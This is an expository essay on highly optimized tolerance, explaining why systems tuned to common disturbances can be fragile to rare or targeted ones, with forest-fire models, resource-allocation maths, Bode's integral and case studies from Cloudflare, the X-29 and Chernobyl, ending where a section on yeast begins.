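# Highly optimized tolerance: why systems tuned to common disturbances can be fragile to rare or targeted ones, and whether this holds for neural networks

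## What robustness and fragility mean, and for which disturbances

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory of why complex systems, engineered or evolved, can withstand large disturbances of some kinds but collapse under small disturbances of others. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed it in the late 1990s. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives computer networks as one example. These networks keep working when traffic varies moderately or a router (a device that passes data along) fails, but they are extremely sensitive to bugs in their software.

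The network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, has shown both robustness and fragility. It spans about 300 cities. *How Cloudflare's systems dynamically route traffic across the globe*, by Tuber, Orden and Grilo, describes how its software moves traffic elsewhere when servers or whole data centers stop working. A companion program simulates such failures in advance. It predicted that if the data center in Christchurch, New Zealand, failed, 99.8% of its traffic would shift to Auckland, which had room for all of it.

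On 18 November 2025, most of the core traffic on Cloudflare's network stopped, and engineers took about three hours to restore most of it. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) attributes the failure to a change in database permissions that made a routine query return duplicate rows. Those rows went into a file listing the traits, or "features", that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. The software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed. Rerouting traffic helped little because every machine received the same file.

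Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company constantly updated its bot detection to stay ahead of attackers, using a system that delivers changes to 90% of servers within seconds. That system helped the network withstand new attacks, but it also spread the faulty file quickly.

### Robustness is a relation

*Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) defines a system as robust if a stated property of it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations, which can be disturbances from the environment or changes to the system's own parts. The system is fragile if it loses that property under those perturbations. We therefore can't say whether Cloudflare's network is robust without specifying the property and the perturbations. A system that is robust to one set of perturbations and fragile to another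 is "robust yet fragile". Showing this about a system tells us little by itself, because almost any system fails under some perturbation. A claim worth testing needs to specify which perturbations cause the failure and why those ones do.

In *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call a property robust if it is insensitive to a disturbance, rather than unchanged by it, because real properties nearly always shift a little when disturbed. They say a researcher must first specify the system and the model that represents it, the measure of performance, the set of perturbations, and the measure of insensitivity. They give "Are bacteria robust?" as an example of a question that cannot be answered as it stands, because it doesn't specify the species and its surroundings, whether the property of interest is growth or movement, or whether the threat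 is heat or a lack of nutrients.

Without these details, results can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Schwarze and colleagues cite a study in which food webs withstood the loss of species better when they were more densely connected. Another study, of species that benefit one another, found the reverse. Links represent eating in the first study and mutual help in the second, so both results can be right.

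Whether a system counts as robust can depend on how insensitivity is measured, even when everything else is fixed. In an imaginary network of 1,000 machines, any of 999 can fail without consequence, but the failure of the remaining one stops all service. Losing one machine therefore reduces service by 0.1% on average across the machines and by 100% in the worst case. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, lean toward the worst case when they define fragility as large, harmful changes in particular properties, caused by specific variations that may be small.

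### Common, anticipated and random disturbances

Writers on HOT often treat several distinctions as one. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) describes a HOT system as robust to "common disturbances the system is designed to handle" and fragile to "rare events and flaws in the design". This combines how often a disturbance occurs with whether the design anticipated it. Common disturbances are often the anticipated ones, but a design can also anticipate a rare disturbance. Whether someone chose the disturbance for its effect is a third distinction, separate from both.

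Disturbances can be common or rare, depending on how often they occur. They are anticipated if the design accounted for them or, for an organism, if they affected enough of its ancestors for natural selection to respond. They can also be random or directed. A random disturbance arises without regard to its effect on the system, while a directed one is chosen because of that effect. Attacks are directed, but a directed disturbance need not be hostile, since each step in training a neural network is also directed.

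Cloudflare's history shows that rare, unanticipated and targeted disturbances are not always the same ones. Losing an entire data center is rare, but the company had planned for it. Floods of hostile traffic are targeted, and they are familiar enough that the company sells protection against them. The oversized file was unanticipated, and nobody had sent it as an attack. The harm a disturbance does is a poor guide to whether somebody caused it deliberately. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file went out.

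The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which Alderson and Doyle recount, shows that a disturbance can be unexpected without being rare. The main flight computer crashed shortly after launch, and control passed to a backup that had crashed moments earlier for the same reason, a fault in code left over from the Ariane 4. The same software failed on both computers, so the fault was not a chance event that day. A backup computer protects against a hardware fault in only one machine, but not against a software fault that both share.

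Targeted disturbances also have no fixed frequency. Someone who knows where a weakness is can expose it every day, even if chance would expose it only once in a century, so we may learn very little about the risk from a record of past accidents.

### Why a chosen change can do what a random one cannot

One reason is that some parts of a system matter far more than others. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, most nodes had few links and a small number had very many. They measured performance by the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

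In the unequal network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left path lengths unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled them. Random removal nearly always hits a node with few links, while an attacker who knows the network's layout can target the hubs. The evenly wired network had no hubs, so it made no substantial difference whether nodes were removed at random or in order of their links. That network was hardly safer overall, because its paths lengthened steadily under random losses that left path lengths in the unequal network unchanged.

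The weak point can also lie in a combination of parts, none of which matters much alone. A simple example is a linear classifier, which sorts data into two classes. It multiplies each input number by a coefficient, adds up the results and picks a class by whether the total passes a threshold. An input of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and only movement along one direction in that space changes the total. A random change has components in all *d* directions. Their squares add up to the square of the change's length, and on average each contributes equally, so the component along that one direction is typically about 1/√*d* of the length. With 2,500 dimensions, a change aimed along that direction therefore moves the total about fifty times as far as a typical random change of the same length.

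In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a classifier of this kind with 2,500 dimensions tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest directed change that altered its label. The ratio is below 50, the square root of 2,500, because the paper uses a strict test, under which noise is too large if it changes the label in more than 1% of random draws. The gap widened as the number of dimensions grew, because the classifier tolerated more random noise while its tolerance of directed changes stayed at 0.1.

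Some disturbances fall between random and freely chosen. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies the most damaging change someone can choose within a limited number of randomly drawn directions. This ranges from random noise, when there is only one direction, to the worst case, when every direction is available. How directed a perturbation is therefore depends partly on how many directions the person can search. Both of these works concern changes to a classifier's inputs, with its internal settings held fixed, so claims about changes to those settings need separate evidence.

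### Optimization, power laws and neural networks

HOT starts from an optimization problem in which a designer divides a limited resource among possible hazards to minimize expected damage. Each hazard has a probability *p* and does damage *D*(*r*), which shrinks as the designer uses a larger amount *r* of the resource to guard against it. Expected damage is the sum of *p* × *D*(*r*) over all hazards. Each further unit of the resource goes wherever it prevents the most expected damage so, other things being equal, frequent hazards get most of the protection and rare ones get little. A hazard that the designer assigns a probability of zero gets none, however destructive it would be. In Carlson and Doyle's model, the hazards are sparks in a forest and the resource is firebreaks.

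A power law is a distribution in which the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size. If the share of events larger than *s* is proportional to 1/*s*, for instance, then events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and this holds at every scale. On a bell curve, by contrast, a value more than two standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 44 draws, and one more than twenty above it turns up less than once in 10⁸⁸. Under a power law, very large events are rare, but a planner cannot ignore them, and a few of them may account for much of the total damage. Carlson and Doyle report that power outages and many quantities on the Internet follow power laws. They nonetheless rank power laws as the least consequential of the four features by which they identify a HOT system. Power laws can also describe quantities other than event sizes, such as the number of links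 per node in the unequal network of Albert and colleagues.

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly calculating how it would respond to a small change in each weight, then moving all the weights a short way in the direction that reduces it fastest. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often to give it a new skill or change its behaviour.

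Adding random noise to a neural network's weights is a random perturbation, while a fine-tuning step is a directed one. Either can make the network lose a property, such as its accuracy on a test or its tendency to refuse certain requests. How far the weights can move before that happens depends partly on the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises in different directions.

### Two disputes

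The first dispute is about where robust-yet-fragile behaviour comes from. Carlson and Doyle trace it to tuning. They argue that a system optimized against expected hazards fits them so closely that flaws and unexpected events do unusual harm. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, hold that this combination of robustness and fragility is not an accident of evolution or engineering. Csete and Doyle go further for systems that work by feedback, describing a "conservation of fragility" law in which gaining robustness in one place increases fragility in another. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, argue that designers have more choice. In their version of the forest model, a designer who gives extra weight to large losses can make disastrous fires far rarer while giving up at most a few percent of the average yield.

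If tuning causes fragility, less tightly optimized systems should be less fragile to surprises. If a conservation law applies, a repair in one place should make something worse elsewhere. If fragility is largely a design choice, some repairs should do little harm elsewhere. Cloudflare's repairs seem at first to fit this last view, though one company's repairs can't settle the question. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically when something goes wrong, and that the completed work would have avoided the November outage. Someone who believes in a conservation law would ask whether slower updates give attackers more time. In its *Code Orange* plan, Cloudflare judged near-instant deployment useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

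The second dispute is about neural networks that still perform well when random noise is added to their weights. These networks might also tolerate directed changes better, so that an attacker or a fine-tuning run would have to move the weights further to do damage. Tolerance of random noise might instead be a poor guide to tolerance of directed changes, because random noise hardly ever points in the few directions that affect performance most. Or whatever makes a network tolerate noise might also make it more fragile to directed changes, which would be the closest parallel to HOT.

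A wide gap between tolerance of noise and tolerance of directed changes does not show that increasing the first reduces the second. In the linear classifier, the gap grew with the number of dimensions, but tolerance of directed changes never fell. Evidence of a trade-off would require comparing networks that do the same task equally well and finding that those that tolerate more noise fail under smaller directed changes.

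## The view that tuning for expected disturbances creates fragility

Carlson and Doyle use a model forest to argue that tuning produces fragility. The model is simple enough that we can follow each step from the designer's aim to the weak points in the result. They stress that it does not realistically represent any particular system and has little to do with managing real forests. The model is useful because it lets us compare a designed forest with a random one that has the same grid, the same number of trees and the same kind of fire. Any difference in how the two respond to a disturbance then comes from where the trees stand.

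### A forest planted at random

The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites (1,024 total), and each site is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one site. If the site is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads to any tree directly above, below, left or right of a burning one, until it has burned the whole connected group, or cluster. Performance is the yield, the share of sites that still hold trees after the spark, averaged over the places where the spark might land. Planting more trees adds to the yield, but it also joins clusters, which makes fires larger.

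Suppose first that each site gets a tree with the same probability, independently of its neighbours. Physicists call this percolation, and use it to study how connected clusters form. *Introducing the Physics of Complex Systems through Videogames* (2026) uses a forest-fire game to show how the density of trees affects the spread of fire. At low density the trees form small separate clusters, and a fire soon dies out. At high density one giant cluster covers most of the grid, and nearly everything burns. The density at which a cluster first spans the grid is the percolation threshold. It depends on the grid's shape and number of dimensions, and is about 0.59 for this kind of grid.

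Random planting gives its highest yield, about 0.59, at the threshold. On a very large grid, the yield is *ρ* − *P*², where *ρ* is the density of trees and *P* is the probability that a given site belongs to the giant cluster. The expected loss is *P*² because the spark hits the giant cluster with probability *P* and then burns a share *P* of the grid. Below the threshold, *P* is zero and the yield equals the density. Above it, *P* climbs steeply. At a density of 0.88, almost every tree belongs to the giant cluster, so *P* is also about 0.88 and the yield is only about 0.11.

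### What design adds

Even a crude plan does much better. Two empty lines of sites down the grid and two across it serve as firebreaks, and trees fill the rest in nine square blocks of 100. The density is again 0.88, but a spark now destroys at most one block. If the spark is equally likely to land anywhere, the yield is 0.79, compared with 0.11 for a random forest with the same number of trees. Carlson and Doyle report in a 2000 letter that even small amounts of design are enough to produce HOT states in percolation models.

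*Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity*, by Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle, presents a series of model forests in which the designer can adjust more and more features. When the designer controls only the overall density, the best density is the percolation threshold. Each additional feature lets the designer make a finer pattern of trees and gaps.

A designer who knows where sparks tend to land can also put the firebreaks where they matter most. Carlson and Doyle assume that the designer knows this, for instance from a record of past fires. In their main example, sparks are most likely in the upper left corner and rapidly become less likely away from it, so that a spark in that corner is more than 10²⁰ times as likely as one in the opposite corner.

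They then plant the forest by a greedy rule. Starting with an empty grid, they put each new tree where it most raises the expected yield, without looking further ahead. Carlson and Doyle liken this to evolution by natural selection because it is local and incremental. The rule also examines very few of the possible forests. At a density of 0.9, it compares about a hundred empty sites for the next tree, but there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ ways to arrange that many gaps on the grid.

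This rule produces firebreaks without specifying them, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an empty site lies between two clusters of 50 trees, each with a 1% chance of catching the spark, and ignore the chance that the spark lands on the empty site itself. The expected loss is 0.01 × 50 for each cluster, or one tree in total. A tree on the empty site would join the clusters into one of 101 trees with a 2% chance of catching fire, raising the expected loss to 2.02 trees. Planting it would add one tree but increase the expected loss by 1.02, so the site should stay empty. If sparks were ten times rarer there, the expected loss would rise by only about 0.10, and planting the tree would be worthwhile. The rule therefore leaves gaps mainly where sparks are common.

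On the 32 by 32 grid, Carlson and Doyle obtained yields above 0.9 in this way. Nothing special happened when the density passed the percolation threshold. The yield kept rising until the density was much higher, then fell as additional trees began to fill the firebreaks. Near the peak yield, firebreaks divided the forest into compact cells, which were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

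### Where the tuned forest is fragile

Planting one tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next cell. This small change can cause much larger damage because it may connect a cell that often catches fire to one that rarely did. For example, a cell of 5 trees with a 20% chance of catching the spark might sit next to a cell of 200 trees with a 0.1% chance. With the firebreak intact, their combined expected loss is 1.2 trees. Planting one tree in the firebreak joins them into a cluster of 206 trees with a 20.1% chance of burning, which raises the expected loss to about 41 trees.

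Not every gap does so much harm. When the greedy rule reaches its peak yield, adding a tree at any remaining empty site lowers the expected yield. The extra tree must raise the expected loss by more than one tree, but the increase could be 1.02 trees or 40. Adding a tree can also do more harm than removing one, which lowers the yield by at most one tree, because an added tree can connect two cells. The tuned forest is thus fragile to flaws that breach the barriers its yield depends on. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes the same pattern in organisms, which may withstand large changes in their surroundings but die when a toxin or microbe damages the regulation that lets them do so.

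The other fragility appears when the walls are intact but sparks land in unexpected places. Carlson and Doyle consider a forest tuned to a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, in which some cells are large because they were expected to burn rarely. They then expose it to sparks that are equally likely everywhere. The frequency of fires now rises in proportion to their size, because a cell's chance of being hit is proportional to its area. A cell of 200 trees burns 40 times as often as a cell of 5.

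Carlson and Doyle point out that a random forest has neither weakness. Adding a tree or changing where sparks land doesn't alter its distribution of fire sizes. But this comparison can mislead, since a dense random forest is insensitive to these disturbances mainly because it already burns down. Under uniform sparks, the average loss grows with the sum of the squares of the cluster sizes, and dividing the same trees into cells can only reduce that sum. So under unexpected sparks, a tuned forest of density 0.9 still does better than a random forest of the same density, in which nine out of ten sparks burn almost everything. The tuned forest does lose much of its advantage over other designs, such as one with equal cells. Because almost any design does better than a dense random forest, we need to compare designs tuned to different degrees to show that tuning has a drawback.

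Carlson and Doyle also say that designers can protect the forest against flaws or multiple sparks if they accept a lower yield. In the forest of nine blocks, doubling the width of each firebreak prevents a single stray tree from connecting two blocks, but reduces the yield from 0.79 to 0.70. Designers can also plant fewer trees than would maximize the yield, an approach the paper describes as common in engineering. In its example of such a forest, the corner where sparks are common contains a checkerboard of single trees, each surrounded by gaps.

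### Four features, and a rival explanation

Carlson and Doyle list four features of HOT systems: high yields that are robust to the uncertainty the design allowed for; extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations; a specialized, structured layout that would hardly ever arise by chance; and event sizes that follow a power law. In *Complexity and robustness* they go further and call the structure and the robust-yet-fragile behaviour "inevitably intertwined". In the forest model, for example, the firebreak that contains a fire is also where one extra tree does the most damage. Wider firebreaks can weaken the link between structure and fragility, though on a small grid they take up land that could hold trees.

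They drew up this list partly to distinguish HOT from self-organized criticality (SOC), a popular explanation of power laws at the time. According to SOC, a system reaches a critical point, like the percolation threshold, through its own dynamics, without anyone tuning it. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes the SOC version of the forest, in which a tree sprouts in every empty site with some fixed probability, regardless of where fires are likely. Growth raises the density and lightning fires lower it, until the two balance. *Formation of Space-Time Structure in a Forest-Fire Model* shows that this requires a double separation of time scales: fires must burn out much faster than trees grow, and lightning must strike much less often than new trees grow.

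Both theories predict power laws, so a power law in a system's failure record does not show which theory applies. Carlson and Doyle therefore rank power laws last among their four features. The other features differ between the theories. At the critical point, clusters are irregular and look similar at different scales, and the density is moderate. In a HOT forest, the cells are compact, their layout reflects the pattern of sparks, and the density is far above the percolation threshold. HOT also produces power laws over a range of densities below the peak yield, whereas a critical system produces them only near one density.

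The theories also make opposite predictions about dimension. In the standard critical models, adding dimensions makes the power law steeper, so large events become relatively rarer. In HOT, removing dimensions makes it steeper, because barriers take fewer resources. A fire on a line can be stopped with one gap at each end, while a fire on a plane needs a gap all the way round it.

Carlson and Doyle suggest a test for systems whose design history is unknown. If a small rearrangement, or replacing a specialized part with a more random one, radically changes a system's behaviour, the system is probably HOT. Their example is water flowing through a pipe. The flow can stay smooth up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how readily a flow becomes turbulent) of about 100,000 in a straight, smooth pipe, but it becomes turbulent below 1,000 in a rough, twisting one. The smooth pipe carries much more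 water at the same pressure, but small vibrations or slight roughness in its wall can remove this advantage.

The test's weakness is that it detects sensitivity rather than optimization. A boulder balanced on a ridge would pass it without having been tuned. To show that tuning causes fragility, a researcher also needs evidence that the sensitive arrangement performs better under common disturbances, as the smooth pipe does, and that design or selection favoured it for that reason.

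### Dividing a limited resource among hazards

In the forest, the effects of tuning are hard to separate from those of geometry, such as which cells share a wall. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, drop most of the geometry and keep the probability *pᵢ* of each hazard *i*, the loss *lᵢ* it causes if it strikes, and the amount *rᵢ* of the total resource *R* used to limit that loss. The designer allocates *R* among the hazards to minimize the expected loss, the sum of *pᵢ* × *lᵢ*. They call this the probability-loss-resource model, and it is the allocation problem from which HOT starts.

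To solve the problem, we need to know how loss falls as protection increases. Doyle and Carlson mostly use a power of the resource, so that *l* is proportional to 1/*r*^*β*, where *β* measures how effective extra protection is. (Their formula also subtracts a constant, so that the loss is zero at *r* = 1, but this doesn't change the best division.) A little more protection against hazard *i* then lowers the expected loss at a rate proportional to *pᵢ*/*rᵢ*^(*β*+1). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every hazard. If it were higher for one than for another, the designer could reduce the expected loss by moving some of the resource to the first from the second. It follows that

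*rᵢ* is proportional to *pᵢ*^(1/(1+*β*)), and *lᵢ* is proportional to *pᵢ*^(−*β*/(1+*β*)).

With *β* = 1, a hazard 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage. For a forest on a plane, *β* = 2, because doubling the number of firebreaks in each direction doubles their total length and cuts the area of each cell to a quarter. In that case, a hazard 1,000 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and does 100 times the damage.

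The second formula gives loss as a fixed power of probability. Inverting it gives the power law, in which probability is proportional to 1/*l*^(1+1/*β*) for large losses. The hazards themselves need not follow a power law, because the relation comes from balancing protection against probability. Manning, Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* explains that the exponent differs between versions of the model. In all of them, large losses occur where disturbances are rare. Doyle and Carlson report a close match between their formula and records of wildfires.

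Data compression is a special case of the model in which *β* = 0 and loss depends on the logarithm of the resource. The "hazards" are the symbols in a message, and the loss is the number of bits needed to write each one. Short codes are scarce because no code may form the beginning of another. If four symbols appear with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits give an average of 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 bits if every code has the same length. If the frequencies reverse, so that the most common symbol becomes one of the rarest, the average rises to about 2.63 bits. The tuned code is now worse than the untuned one, but only moderately, because a logarithm grows slowly. The fragility of an optimized design therefore depends on how fast losses grow as protection shrinks, as well as on how closely the design is tuned.

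With *β* = 1 the penalty can be much larger. Suppose hazard A has probability 0.99, hazard B has probability 0.01, the total resource is 1, and the loss from each hazard is 1 divided by the resource assigned to it. Expected loss is lowest when the resource is divided in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which are about 0.995 and 0.1. This puts about 0.909 of the resource on A and 0.091 on B. The table compares that design with an even split and with a split in proportion to the probabilities themselves.

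| Resource on A and B | Loss if A strikes | Loss if B strikes | Expected loss | Expected loss if the probabilities swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tuned: 0.909 and 0.091 | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 | 10.85 |
| Proportional: 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 100.00 | 2.00 | 99.01 |

Tuning cuts the expected loss by 40%, from 2.00 to 1.20, but hazard B then does more than five times as much damage as under the even split. The designer has accepted this damage, which one event in a hundred will cause even if every estimate is right. The loss of 10.85 comes instead from a mistake about the probabilities, which the calculation did not allow for.

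In this example, tuning for expected hazards also gives some robustness to errors about how common they are. The tuned design beats the even split as long as hazard B accounts for less than about 9.1% of events, which is nine times the assumed frequency. A complete swap of the two hazards' frequencies is far outside that range.

A more fragile design does not always perform better. The proportional split is far more fragile than the tuned design, yet under the expected hazards it does no better than the even split. The optimum gives hazard B nine times its proportional share, because the first bit of protection against a neglected hazard is very valuable. A designer who gives rare hazards less protection than the optimum is making a mistake, and HOT does not explain the resulting fragility.

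Doyle and Carlson conclude that wrong assumptions about probabilities can be disastrous, especially for hazards that the designer thought very unlikely. In their account, a more closely tuned design performs better but may carry more risk. They also mention kinds of disturbance the system was never designed to handle, such as a new virus or an invasive species, against which the existing resources may not work at all. The two-hazard calculation does not cover this case, because it assumes that a unit of resource works equally well against either hazard and that the designer has a complete list of hazards.

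### What the argument needs

The argument assumes that protection is scarce. If it were unlimited, the designer could guard fully against every hazard without trading one off against another. In the forest model, protection stops being scarce as the grid grows. On a grid a million sites wide with a thousand firebreaks in each direction, the firebreaks take up about 0.2% of the land, and each fire burns about a millionth of it. Doubling the firebreaks' width, so that no single stray tree could connect two cells, would take up only another 0.2%. Manning and colleagues call this a pathology of the lattice model, which arises because trees fill an area while firebreaks only run along its edges. They discuss versions that avoid it by putting an explicit price or a fixed limit on firebreaks. In a real system, one would have to measure whether protection is scarce.

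It also needs a known and uneven distribution of hazards. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best forest has cells of equal size and no neglected region, although a gap in a wall still does harm. If the designer knows exactly where the next spark will land, the best forest leaves that one site empty and nothing burns. The tuning Carlson and Doyle describe falls between these extremes, where the designer knows only how likely a spark is at each site.

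The odds must also stay the same after the design is in place. Doyle and Carlson list among their strongest assumptions that the probability of a hazard does not depend on how much protection it gets. This is reasonable for lightning, but not for attacks, which have no fixed frequency. An attacker who can choose between hazards A and B will choose B every time. The tuned design will then lose 10.95 each time, compared with 2.00 for the even split, even if the designer was right about how often B occurs by chance. The calculation thus separates two claims that HOT tends to treat as one. Fragility to a changed environment depends on how far the odds move, while fragility to a directed attack depends only on the largest loss the design allows.

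Finally, the argument requires a designer who minimizes average loss. In an average, a large chance of a small reduction in loss can offset a small chance of a large loss, which is why the tuned design leaves hazard B so poorly guarded. The average must also include losses across the whole system. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* replaces the single designer with many self-interested players who decide independently, so none has to count the damage a fire does to a neighbour's trees. A designer who cared only about the worst possible loss would choose the even split in the two-hazard example. Newman and colleagues' "constrained optimization with limited deviations" (COLD) gives extra weight to large losses, which puts it between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the worst.

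## The view that fragility can be moved but not removed

In the forest model, designers could protect against flaws by accepting a lower yield. John Doyle, the medical researcher Marie Csete and several control theorists make a stronger claim about feedback systems. Under Csete and Doyle's "conservation of fragility" law, robustness to some disturbances comes with fragility to others, whatever controller the designer chooses. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* calls the same law "conservation of robustness" and illustrates it with a model in which feedback regulates the number of cells in a population. Stronger feedback suppresses slow fluctuations better but amplifies somewhat faster ones more. The law rests on a theorem that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 in his work on amplifiers.

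### How feedback can amplify a disturbance

A feedback loop measures a system's output, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Suppose a disturbance would push the output off target by *d*, and the loop applies a correction of −*Ly*, where *y* is the remaining error and *L* is the loop's gain. Then *y* = *d* − *Ly*, so *y* = *d*/(1 + *L*). The factor 1/(1 + *L*) is the sensitivity, *S*. With a gain of 9, *S* is 0.1, so the remaining error is a tenth of *d*.

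Real corrections arrive late, which hardly matters for a slow disturbance. But if a disturbance alternates quickly enough, the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the same way as the disturbance, so the gain is in effect negative. A gain of −0.5 makes *S* equal to 2, which doubles the disturbance, and a gain of −0.9 makes *S* equal to 10. At a gain of −1, the loop oscillates even without a disturbance. *S* therefore depends on the disturbance's frequency *ω*, measured in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). The loop shrinks disturbances at frequencies where |*S*|, the size of *S*, is below 1, and amplifies them where it is above 1.

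Csete and Doyle's main example is a feedback loop that adds up its corrections over time. It eventually cancels any constant disturbance completely, even if the strength of its parts varies a hundredfold. Its gain at frequency *ω* is *K*/(*iω*(*iω* + *c*)), where *K* is the overall strength of the feedback, *c* is the speed of the sensor and *i*, the square root of −1, represents shifts in timing. The table shows the results for three choices of *K* and *c*.

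| Feedback strength *K* | Sensor speed *c* | Share of a slow disturbance (0.1 rad/s) that gets through | Largest amplification at any frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 times |
| 100 | 20 | 2% | 1.15 times |

Strengthening only the feedback makes the loop far more robust to slow disturbances and far more fragile to some faster ones. Speeding up the sensor as well makes the loop better on both measures than the one with the weakest feedback. The loop still amplifies disturbances over a wide range of higher frequencies, but only slightly at each frequency.

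### Bode's integral

Bode's theorem makes this exact. If the system and its controller are stable with the feedback disconnected, then

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0.

The logarithm is negative where the loop shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas are equal when the integral is zero. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive. For example, if errors grow as *e*^(*pt*) without feedback, the integral is π*p*, so the area of amplification must exceed the area of suppression by π*p*.

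In this form, the theorem applies to a loop that has one measured output and one control input and is stable once connected. The loop must also be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and its parts must not change over time. Its gain must fall faster than 1/*ω* at high frequencies, because a loop with a gain of exactly *K*/(*iω*) shrinks disturbances at every frequency. Real loops nearly always meet this last condition, since sensors, motors and chemical reactions all add lags.

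Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold at every frequency from 0 to 10 rad/s. This contributes an area of 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, so amplification at other frequencies must contribute +23. If that amplification is spread evenly over 100 rad/s, disturbances there grow by a factor of only about 1.26, but if it is confined to 10 rad/s, they grow tenfold.

Although Bode's integral conserves this area, the total harm from disturbances can still change. Suppose that 99% of the disturbances' power (their mean square size) lies below 10 rad/s, and that the other 1% is spread evenly across the band that the loop amplifies. If that band is 100 rad/s wide, control reduces the total power by about 97%. If it is 10 rad/s wide, the amplified 1% has as much power as the whole original disturbance, so control achieves nothing. Someone who knows the loop could instead put all of a disturbance's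 power at the worst frequency. Control would then increase the disturbance's amplitude by 26% with the wide band and tenfold with the narrow one.

### How thinly the amplification can be spread

In practice, a designer can't make the amplification negligible by spreading it over thousands of radians per second, although this arithmetic allows it. Stein (1989) explains why in *Respect the Unstable*. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can move but never get rid of. Spreading it very thinly would require the loop to respond with precisely the right strength and timing over a huge range of frequencies, and physical equipment becomes hard to predict above some frequency. Stein calls that limit the available bandwidth, and nearly all the amplification has to fit below it. In the tenfold example, an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s leaves 30 rad/s for the amplification, which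 makes it about 2.2-fold.

Unstable systems use up this space faster. Stein's example is balancing a stick upright on one's hand. A shorter stick falls faster, with *p* = √(gravity/length). Human reactions limit the available bandwidth to about 10–15 rad/s. If we take 12.5 rad/s and spread the amplification evenly, |*S*| is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. At such high values, small imperfections are enough to make the loop unstable, which is why people cannot balance very short sticks.

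The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was about as unstable at some speeds as a 30-centimetre stick balanced upright. Its designers accepted this to make it more efficient in supersonic flight. Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and calculated that any controller would amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. The best design he could find tolerated 35 degrees of extra lag before becoming unstable, less than the military standard of 45. Several teams had already failed to find an acceptable controller. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption, and it completed 374 test flights without incident.

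Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis with detailed models of the X-29. In one model, the area was 9.587, or π times the aircraft's instability, for three versions of the control loop, but the peak amplification and available bandwidth varied. Adding the sensor and filters to the basic loop reduced the available bandwidth from about 25 to 16 rad/s and raised the peak. Then adding a circuit to compensate for lag increased the bandwidth to about 40 rad/s and lowered the peak. Stein had treated available bandwidth as fixed by the hardware, but it also depended on the control law. Grauer applied the method to a newer aircraft, the X-59, as well, and concluded that it gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a design.

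Feedback also creates a fragility that Bode's integral does not describe. An unstable system depends on its controller, and every real controller is limited in how strongly and quickly it can act. In a simulation of the X-29 with a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move, the aircraft recovered from small commands but went out of control after slightly larger ones. Stein attributes the 1989 crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter to unstable oscillations involving such limits, and a redesigned version crashed for similar reasons in 1993.

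Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was stable at full power but unstable at low power, where more steam strengthened the reaction, which then produced still more steam. Rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident in 1986, operators ran it at 200 megawatts with most control rods withdrawn and some automatic shutdown circuits switched off. When the power began to climb, the remaining control was too weak and too slow to stop it. Stein argues that the plant would have survived if operators had been unable to disable those circuits. If he is right, much of this fragility was avoidable, because preventing operators from disabling the circuits would have reduced it without making the reactor correspondingly fragile elsewhere.

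### A test case in yeast

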